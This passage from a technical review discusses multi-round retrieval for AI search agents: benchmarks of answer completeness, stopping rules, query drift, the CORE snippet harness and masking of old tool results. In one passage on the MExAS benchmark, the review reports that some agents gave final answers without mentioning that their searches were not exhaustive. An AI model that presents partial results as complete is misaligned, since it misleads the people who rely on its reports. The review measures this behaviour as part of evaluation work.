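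As of late 2026, the best agents score near the maximum on BrowseComp-Plus. In tests by Vuong and colleagues, GPT-5.4 retrieved about 94 percent of the evidence in an average of 17 searches, though it found far less in larger corpora. An agent can get a short answer right with part of the evidence missing, so these scores are a poor guide to whether it could produce a complete explanation or list.

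Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, directly measured how complete answers were. Experts listed the aspects a good answer to each StackExchange question must cover, about four per question, and weighted them by importance. GPT-5-mini then answered 175 of these questions after exactly one, two or three searches that each returned five passages, and GPT-5 graded how well each answer covered the aspects.

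| Retriever | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Reasoner-8B | 4.14 | 4.40 | 4.42 |
| BM25 | 3.82 | 4.19 | 4.25 |
| INSTRUCTOR-XL | 3.54 | 4.09 | 4.26 |

Completeness is scored from 1 to 5. The second round brought most of the gain, and the weakest retriever improved the most. One round with the best retriever gave nearly the same completeness as two with BM25, so later rounds partly made up for poor ranking in the first. The amount of text grew with each round, so the experiment doesn't show how much a higher cutoff would have achieved. When GPT-5-mini could choose when to stop, it searched 5.7 times on average with BM25, and its completeness score rose to 4.50.

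Longer reports leave much more out. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 144 research tasks built from networks of linked facts in Wikipedia, with about 300 facts to check per task. It scores reports for breadth, meaning how many of the main directions a report covers, and depth, meaning how far it follows each chain of related facts. The best of 16 research agents reached 57.0 percent on the combined measure. Missing evidence accounts for only part of the shortfall, because the agents received only the question, and a writer may reasonably leave out facts that a checklist includes.

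A request for a complete list leaves less room for such choices. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) gives the example of identifying every mRNA vaccine clinical trial that began in 2024. The agent has to gather items from many sources, recognise duplicates, and decide that nothing is left to find, which no search result can confirm.

Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, measured this on corpora in which every document was already labeled. Their ten tasks include finding all the papers that report a certain drug reaction and all the court opinions that misstate an earlier ruling. The corpora range from 4,700 to 291,000 documents, of which about 5 percent are relevant. Agents could search the files and write programs, and each ran 100 times on random halves of the corpora. For comparison, they also had a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, read every document.

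| System | Tokens processed per token of corpus | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.06 | 64.9% | 62.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.08 | 65.0% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.56 | 60.9% | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 1.61 | 43.5% | 80.8% |

When the agents received 100 documents, half of them relevant, they separated the relevant from the irrelevant with an F1 of 93 to 94, so judging documents was not their main difficulty. This test is easier than picking out one relevant document in twenty, but as in the oracle test, the agents did well when they were given the evidence.

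The two OpenAI agents usually read a small sample, wrote a program with rules for recognising relevant documents, and refined the rules over several rounds. The largest task was to find every statement contradicted by its accompanying passage. GPT-6.1 Sol found 17.7 percent of the contradictions, and 98.9 percent of the documents never appeared in its context window. On that task and two of the legal ones, 84 to 98 percent of the documents that the OpenAI agents missed had never been in their windows, whereas when they had read most of a relevant document, they returned it 91 percent of the time. More rounds did not make up for a larger corpus. The two agents' recall fell from 80 and 84 percent on a tenth of each corpus to 48 and 53 percent on the whole.

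Claude Opus 5.5 usually divided the corpus among dozens of copies of a smaller model, and its recall barely fell as the corpus grew. GPT-6 Luna matched that recall by reading everything, at about an eleventh of the cost, but it returned many more irrelevant documents. For a list like this, a model can judge each document on its own, and finding one does little to help find the next, so a retrieval loop loses the advantage it has on a chain of facts.

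Readers of the results often would not have known that anything was missing. In 184 of 200 runs, the OpenAI agents did not mention in their final message that the search had not been exhaustive. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged in 72 of 100 runs that its list might be incomplete.

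## Where multi-round retrieval fails: stopping, drift and a window that fills again

Unlike single-round retrieval, multi-round retrieval can still go wrong after the first query. The system must decide after every round whether to search again, and it bases each new query on what it has concluded so far. Every round also adds text to the context window. Any of these can keep a premise out of the final explanation, even when the corpus contains it and the right query would find it.

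### Stopping too early or too late

A loop stops too early if it answers while a needed premise is still missing. On the river question, this happens if the system learns that Ilse Tarn built the clock and then guesses the river. It stops too late if it keeps searching after it has every premise it needs. A fourth search on the river question would use more tokens, and it might return a sentence about a different river that supplied Velby a century ago, which could lead the model to abandon the right answer.

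Astaraki and colleagues, whose chemistry study compared iterative retrieval with gold evidence, measured both mistakes by having a language model audit the log of each run. The auditor estimated hop coverage, the share of a question's hops whose key entity or relation appeared in the retrieved passages or in the model's partial answers. It also estimated a support score, the share of sentences in the partial answers that at least one passage supported. A run counted as stopping early if it met both of these conditions:

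- It used fewer searches than the question had hops.
- Its hop coverage was below 80 percent, or its support score was below 60 percent.

Each question had at most four hops, so coverage below 80 percent means at least one hop was missing. A run counted as stopping late if an earlier round had already supplied enough evidence for its answer.

On questions that the models couldn't answer from memory, accuracy averaged 61.5 percent for runs that stopped early, 73.2 percent for runs that stopped late and 74.2 percent for the rest. The last two figures don't differ significantly, and the researchers conclude that late stopping mostly wastes tokens. But the comparison favours late stopping, because a run can count as late only if it found evidence for its answer, while the rest include runs that used all five searches without finding enough. Among runs with equally good evidence, the extra searches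 may have lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

The rate of early stopping ranged from 3.2 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 22.9 percent for GPT-5 among the eight models for which the paper's tables agree. The tables conflict on the other three. One table lists GPT-4o at 35.0 percent, but two other tables imply about 7 percent. The lower number fits better with the paper's description of GPT-4o as tending to search for too long. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large had the same tendency and used four or five searches on many questions, regardless of how few hops they needed.

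GPT-5 often stopped searching early when it could already answer from memory. Among the multi-hop questions it had answered correctly from memory, it stopped after the compulsory first search, with at least one hop missing, in 124 of 390 cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did this in 305 cases. Stopping early may not harm a short answer, but it leaves part of an explanation without retrieved evidence. GPT-5 could find the evidence, since it covered every hop in 89.1 percent of the runs in which it tried to verify its remembered answer.

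### Rules for when to stop

Most systems use fixed budgets. Ji and colleagues report that these can work well on the dataset for which researchers tuned them. However, fixed budgets transfer poorly to questions with a different number of hops or more distractors.

Letting a trained agent decide when to search doesn't solve the problem. *Search-R1* and similar agents are trained with a reward based on the final answer, which doesn't measure whether a particular search was useful. *SAAS* (2026) reports that an agent trained this way came to search by default, even on questions that didn't need it, and kept searching after it had enough information. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each search didn't reliably fix this, because the point at which searching stops being useful changes as the model learns.

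A simple alternative, used in *TASR* (2026), is to stop the loop once the model gives the same answer in two successive rounds and that answer leads the others by a large enough margin. The rule needs no trained stopping model, and the tests used the same threshold for all 32 combinations of model, retriever and corpus. However, the loop would also stop if the model confidently guessed the same wrong river after two useless searches, because a repeated answer shows only that the latest search didn't change it.

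Park, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Stop-RAG*, trained a controller to predict whether another round would help. For each of the two possible actions, the controller estimates *Q*, the expected quality of the final answer, and stops when

$$Q(s,\text{stop})\ge Q(s,\text{continue}),$$

where *s* is the current state of the run, including what it has retrieved. The controller learns from complete runs, which continue past the points where a rule might have ended them. On multi-step questions, it did better than a fixed number of rounds and better than asking a language model whether to stop.

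The rule in *HALT* (2026) is closer to a test of completeness, because the loop stops when it has covered each required hop rather than when the evidence or the answer looks good enough as a whole. On the river question, it would continue until it had evidence for the maker, the town and the river. The rule depends on knowing which hops the question requires. If the system's list left out the town, the loop could stop with the same gap as before.

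Even a perfect stopping rule can't supply evidence that the searches never find. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) points out that if *Search-R1* can't produce the correct answer after any of the available rounds, choosing a different round won't help. The paper also tests a learned rule that judges whether the evidence is sufficient and what is missing. The rule reduced the number of searches and kept the loss of accuracy within a preset limit of two percentage points, but the paper cautions that this doesn't establish that the rule stops safely.

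A system also needs a way to stop without an answer. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes stopping because the evidence is sufficient from stopping because more searching is unlikely to help. In the second case, the system reports that it can't answer reliably. The same language model analyses the evidence and makes both stopping decisions, so if it misreads a passage, it may also stop at the wrong time.

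Researchers have tested these adaptive rules on only a few benchmarks, and Ji and colleagues describe them as poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data. A company that uses one on its own documents can't assume that the published threshold will work the same way.

### When a wrong conclusion becomes the next query

Suppose the first search on the river question returns the sentence about Ilse Tarn and one about another clockmaker called Tarn, who worked in Orrin. The model confuses the two and concludes that the clock came from Orrin. Its next query, "Which river supplies Orrin?", finds a true sentence that answers it. Later rounds don't expose the mistake, because every query assumes that Orrin is the right town. This is drift. Mishra and colleagues list a form of it, in which one invented fact leads to others, among the main risks of letting models control retrieval.

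The chemistry study measured several failures of this kind. The table also includes early stopping for comparison. The accuracy figures cover only questions that a model couldn't answer from memory.

| Failure | How often | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one hop never retrieved | 16% of questions on average | 77.9% | 49.2% |
| Search fixated on a similar but wrong term | 11–26%, depending on model and tally | 84.8% | 30.9% |
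| Stopped early | 3–23% across eight models | 73–74% | 61.5% |

GPT-5 missed hops most often (on about 29 percent of questions) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often (about 9 percent). In one example, the chain ran from coordination polymers, through a helicene (a spiral-shaped molecule), to metal ions. The model retrieved passages about the polymers and the metals but none about the helicene. It still gave the correct answer, "a coordination polymer".

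The study also counted how often a model lost track of an entity. If a partial answer named a key compound and the next query mentioned none of the compounds named there, the auditor flagged the query. These flags were most common at the second search, where GPT-4o's rate reached 47.2 percent, and became less common in later rounds for every model. Astaraki and colleagues interpret the peak as self-correction, in which models abandon a weak first idea for a better one. Some of the missing entities may instead have been correct links that the model dropped by mistake. The measure can't separate these cases because it records only that an entity disappeared, not whether it was still needed.

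Fixation was the most harmful failure. In one example, the model had to name the class of ligands (molecules that bind to a metal atom) that works alongside a second class, which the question described but didn't name. The first search returned a sentence naming both classes. But later searches kept returning material about phosphines, which belong to the second class, and the model gave phosphines as its answer instead of the class it was asked for.

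To compare the failures, the researchers multiplied how often each one occurred by the associated drop in accuracy. Across the models, this came to between 7.3 and 13.0 percentage points for fixation, between 1.5 and 6.0 for missed hops, and at most 3.9 for early stopping. Fixing a problem might not raise accuracy by the same amount, because a hard question can cause a missed hop, a fixation and a wrong answer all at once. Fixation also partly overlaps with failure by definition, since a run counts as fixated when its evidence is mostly about the wrong thing.

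### Evidence found but not used

The most frequent problem in the chemistry study occurred after retrieval had succeeded. On average, the retrieved passages contained the correct entity or claim in 87.3 percent of wrong answers, ranging from 71.8 percent for GPT-5 to 95.6 percent for Mistral Large. Under a stricter count, 58.6 percent of wrong answers came from runs that had retrieved evidence for every hop.

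Astaraki and colleagues treat these cases as failures to combine evidence, but their harness may have caused some of them. It removed most older passages after each round, while the auditor counted evidence found in any round. A model could therefore retrieve the right passage in its first search and no longer have it when it wrote its answer. Other answers were nearly correct. One model answered "actinide chemistry", which includes the expected answer, "uranium chemistry".

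*Beyond Static Retrieval* found a related problem when it added IRCoT's loop of reasoning and retrieval to HippoRAG2, a system that retrieves from graphs. Recall rose from 74.4 to 78.9 percent in the top five results and from 83.1 to 88.8 percent in the top ten. But even without the loop, HippoRAG2 already had about 95 percent of the needed documents in its top 100. The extra rounds helped mainly by moving these documents up the ranking, and many still ranked too low for the model to use. Passing more results to the model added noise along with the missing documents.

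The most important documents were those that connected two others, like the sentence about Tarn's workplace. The extra rounds helped little or slightly reduced accuracy on questions that compare two named things.

The study's proposed remedy uses two queries per round, one for the answer and one for a connecting fact. After the last round, the model writes out its chain of reasoning, and a second check moves the documents that fit it to the top. This improved results across several graph systems. It should work less well once a run has drifted, because a chain that goes through Orrin would promote documents about Orrin.

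### Each round adds text

Multi-round retrieval began as a way around the limited context window, but a long run eventually fills the window too. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that text returned by tools made up more than 85 percent of what was in the windows of several Qwen models by the end of their runs on BrowseComp-Plus. The models' own reasoning and queries made up most of the rest.

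The cost grows faster than the window fills, because the model processes the whole history again at every turn. If each of *n* searches adds *a* tokens, the final window holds *an* tokens, but the total number processed is

$$a+2a+\dots+na=\frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

With 40 searches of 4,459 tokens each, the window ends up holding about 178,000 tokens, and the model processes about 3.7 million in total. A server can avoid much of this work by storing its calculations for text it has already processed, but only if that text stays exactly the same.

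Short runs are still cheap. The chemistry study's runs of up to five searches cost about $110 in total (roughly nine cents per question) with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about $40 (roughly three cents per question) with DeepSeek R1.

Designers can respond by making each search return less text or by removing text already in the window.

### CORE: searching long passages and returning short snippets

A fragment such as "she never worked outside Velby" is hard to retrieve without the surrounding text that names Ilse Tarn. The agent, however, may need only that fragment, and everything else in the passage takes up space for the rest of the run. Vuong and colleagues designed their harness, CORE, to search long passages and return short pieces of them. It works with existing agents without retraining them:

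1. Before any question arrives, CORE divides each document into passages of up to 1,024 tokens. Neighbouring passages share 256 tokens, so a statement near a boundary is less likely to lose its context.
2. The agent writes one or more queries. A dense retriever adds the reasoning that the agent wrote in the same turn to each query and finds the 300 closest passages.
3. A second model reranks these 300 by comparing individual tokens, and CORE keeps ten, from different documents where possible.
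4. CORE divides each of the ten into about 20 overlapping segments and returns only the best one, which is roughly a tenth of the passage.
5. If a snippet looks useful but incomplete, the agent can name the document and state what it wants to know. CORE finds the passage in that document that fits best and returns it with the one before it.
6. If a later search finds a snippet that the agent has already seen, CORE returns a short reference to it instead of the text.

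Steps 3 and 4 use the same calculation. The reranker gives every token its own embedding, $h_i$ for the tokens of the query and $v_j$ for those of the passage. It then scores the passage by finding the best match for each query token and adding up the results:

$$s(q,p)=\sum_i\max_j\,(h_i\cdot v_j).$$

For the query "Which river supplies Velby?", the tokens for "river" and "Velby" each add the score of their closest match anywhere in the passage. To score a segment, CORE repeats the sum using only the tokens in that segment. It has already calculated all the products, so it can choose a snippet without running a model again.

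Vuong and colleagues tested the parts of CORE on BrowseComp-Plus with Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B as the agent. With dense retrieval of whole passages, the agent answered 62.6 percent of questions correctly. Reranking and snippets raised this to 70.8 percent, and adding expansion on request and replacing repeats raised it to 80.1 percent.

Shorter results can't fully explain these gains. The first addition changed which passages the agent saw as well as how much of each one. The second let the agent read more text around a snippet, so part of the 9.3-point gain may have come from making up for snippets that were too short. OpenResearcher, an existing harness in which agents can search, open documents and find exact phrases, reached 79.9 percent with the same model, so CORE hardly improved on it for that agent.

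GPT-5.4 benefited more. The table compares CORE with OpenResearcher and with the Tongyi DeepResearch harness, in which a separate model reads whole documents and reports what is relevant. All three used the same index of passages. The Wikipedia test has 232 different questions and a corpus of 6 million articles, while BrowseComp-Plus has 100,000 documents.

| Test and harness | Correct answers | Evidence recall | Searches per question | Tokens per search | Median peak context |
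|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.7% | 81.5% | 4.5 | 26,316 | 93,500 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, OpenResearcher | 91.5% | 89.6% | 12.1 | 3,690 | 35,323 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, CORE | 94.9% | 94.5% | 16.8 | 3,365 | 42,732 |
| Wikipedia, Tongyi DeepResearch | 30.2% | 28.2% | 9.1 | 26,068 | 264,668 |
| Wikipedia, OpenResearcher | 42.7% | 49.4% | 30.9 | 4,994 | 229,042 |
| Wikipedia, CORE | 51.3% | 57.9% | 41.7 | 4,459 | 257,004 |

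CORE returned the least text per search, but GPT-5.4 used the space this saved to search more often. On BrowseComp-Plus, CORE's searches returned about 57,000 tokens per question in total, compared with 45,000 for OpenResearcher and 118,000 for Tongyi DeepResearch, not counting text that agents read by opening documents. CORE's advantage over OpenResearcher may therefore come partly from the extra searches.

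The Wikipedia results show more clearly what happens when evidence is hard to find. Recall was 57.9 percent. Repetition among documents partly explained CORE's low recall on ClimbMix, but it can't explain this figure, because the Wikipedia questions average fewer than two marked articles each. After more than 40 searches, GPT-5.4 had still missed much of the evidence, and its window typically held about six times as much text as on BrowseComp-Plus.

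The context window fills more slowly with CORE, but it still fills, because CORE never removes anything the agent has already seen. Vuong and colleagues suggest combining it with methods that shorten the history. This would need some care, because a reference to a snippet "already shown above" is useless once another component has deleted the snippet. The agent would have to notice that the snippet is missing and open the document again.

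### Summarising, rewriting or masking the history

The methods that shorten the history differ in what they keep:

| Method | What stays in the window | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| ReSum | a periodic summary of the run so far | exact wording, sources and details that seemed unimportant at the time |
| AgentFold | summaries of parts of the run, at different levels of detail | the same, especially in parts that it has condensed most |
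| IterResearch | a working report, which the agent updates at each step | anything that the agent didn't write into the report |
| Masking | all the reasoning and queries, but only recent results | the text of older results, until the agent opens the page again |

Summaries and reports keep the window small, but the model has to predict what will matter later. It might leave out the sentence that Tarn never worked outside Velby because it seems irrelevant in the round that finds it. Mistakes can also become harder to detect. If the summary includes the claim that the clock came from Orrin but omits the sentence supporting it, the model has nothing to check the claim against in later rounds. Summaries also take extra computation, and Zhang and colleagues note that rewriting the history can prevent a server from reusing its stored calculations. AgentFold requires its own format for calling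 tools, which makes it harder to add to an existing agent.

Masking is simpler because no model has to write anything. In the version Zhang and colleagues tested, results from the five most recent turns stayed in full. A placeholder replaced each older result and recorded which tool the agent had used and with what query. Error messages stayed so that the agent wouldn't repeat its mistakes. The harness also saved every page outside the window, so the agent could reopen any of them without a new search.

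The researchers compared runs with and without masking for many pairs of models and retrievers. These are some of the results on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Agent | Retriever | Correct without masking | Correct with masking | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | BM25 | 28.9% | 35.5% | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | AgentIR-4B | 62.9% | 74.6% | 53.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | AgentIR-4B | 72.5% | 76.2% | 21.4 |
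| gpt-oss-120B | AgentIR-4B | 79.4% | 79.5% | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AgentIR-4B | 80.5% | 84.3% | 57.7 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | AgentIR-4B | 80.7% | 79.6% | 48.3 |

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by how much useful evidence the retriever finds and how well the model ignores the rest. BM25 finds little evidence for masking to uncover. AgentIR, a dense retriever built for search agents, finds plenty, and masking helps models that would otherwise be distracted by the surrounding noise. The strongest models can already ignore noise, so removing old results mostly removes evidence they might have used. DeepSeek V4 Flash doesn't fit this account well, since it gained almost four points despite a high starting score.

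gpt-oss-120B had the largest loss, 4.8 points on GAIA, a set of questions for agents that search the live web. The percentages fit a test of 103 questions, so the loss is probably five fewer correct answers and may be partly due to chance. The same model gained 8.0 points on another live-web test.

An unchanged average can hide many changes in individual answers. For Qwen3.5-35B, masking corrected about three answers for every one it spoiled. For gpt-oss-120B, the numbers were about equal, so the gains and losses cancelled out. When masking spoiled an answer, the agent searched for pages again and reopened them, and processed more tokens in total than it had without masking, whereas the total usually fell when masking corrected an answer.

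Masking often does little harm because models give little attention to old results. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the models gave 53.7 percent of their attention to their own earlier reasoning and 25.6 percent to tool results, although the results were far longer. About two thirds of the attention to results went to the most recent tenth of the turns. The agents mostly reopened either the page they had just found or the first page of the run.

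These tests used open models and scored only final answers. An agent that writes an explanation after 40 turns has a harder task, because masking has removed the text of most of its premises. Since the pages are stored, the harness could record which passage supports each conclusion and put those passages back into the window before the agent writes its explanation, though the study didn't test this. For most questions they would fit easily, because a chain of reasoning usually needs only a few of the hundreds of passages an agent retrieves.
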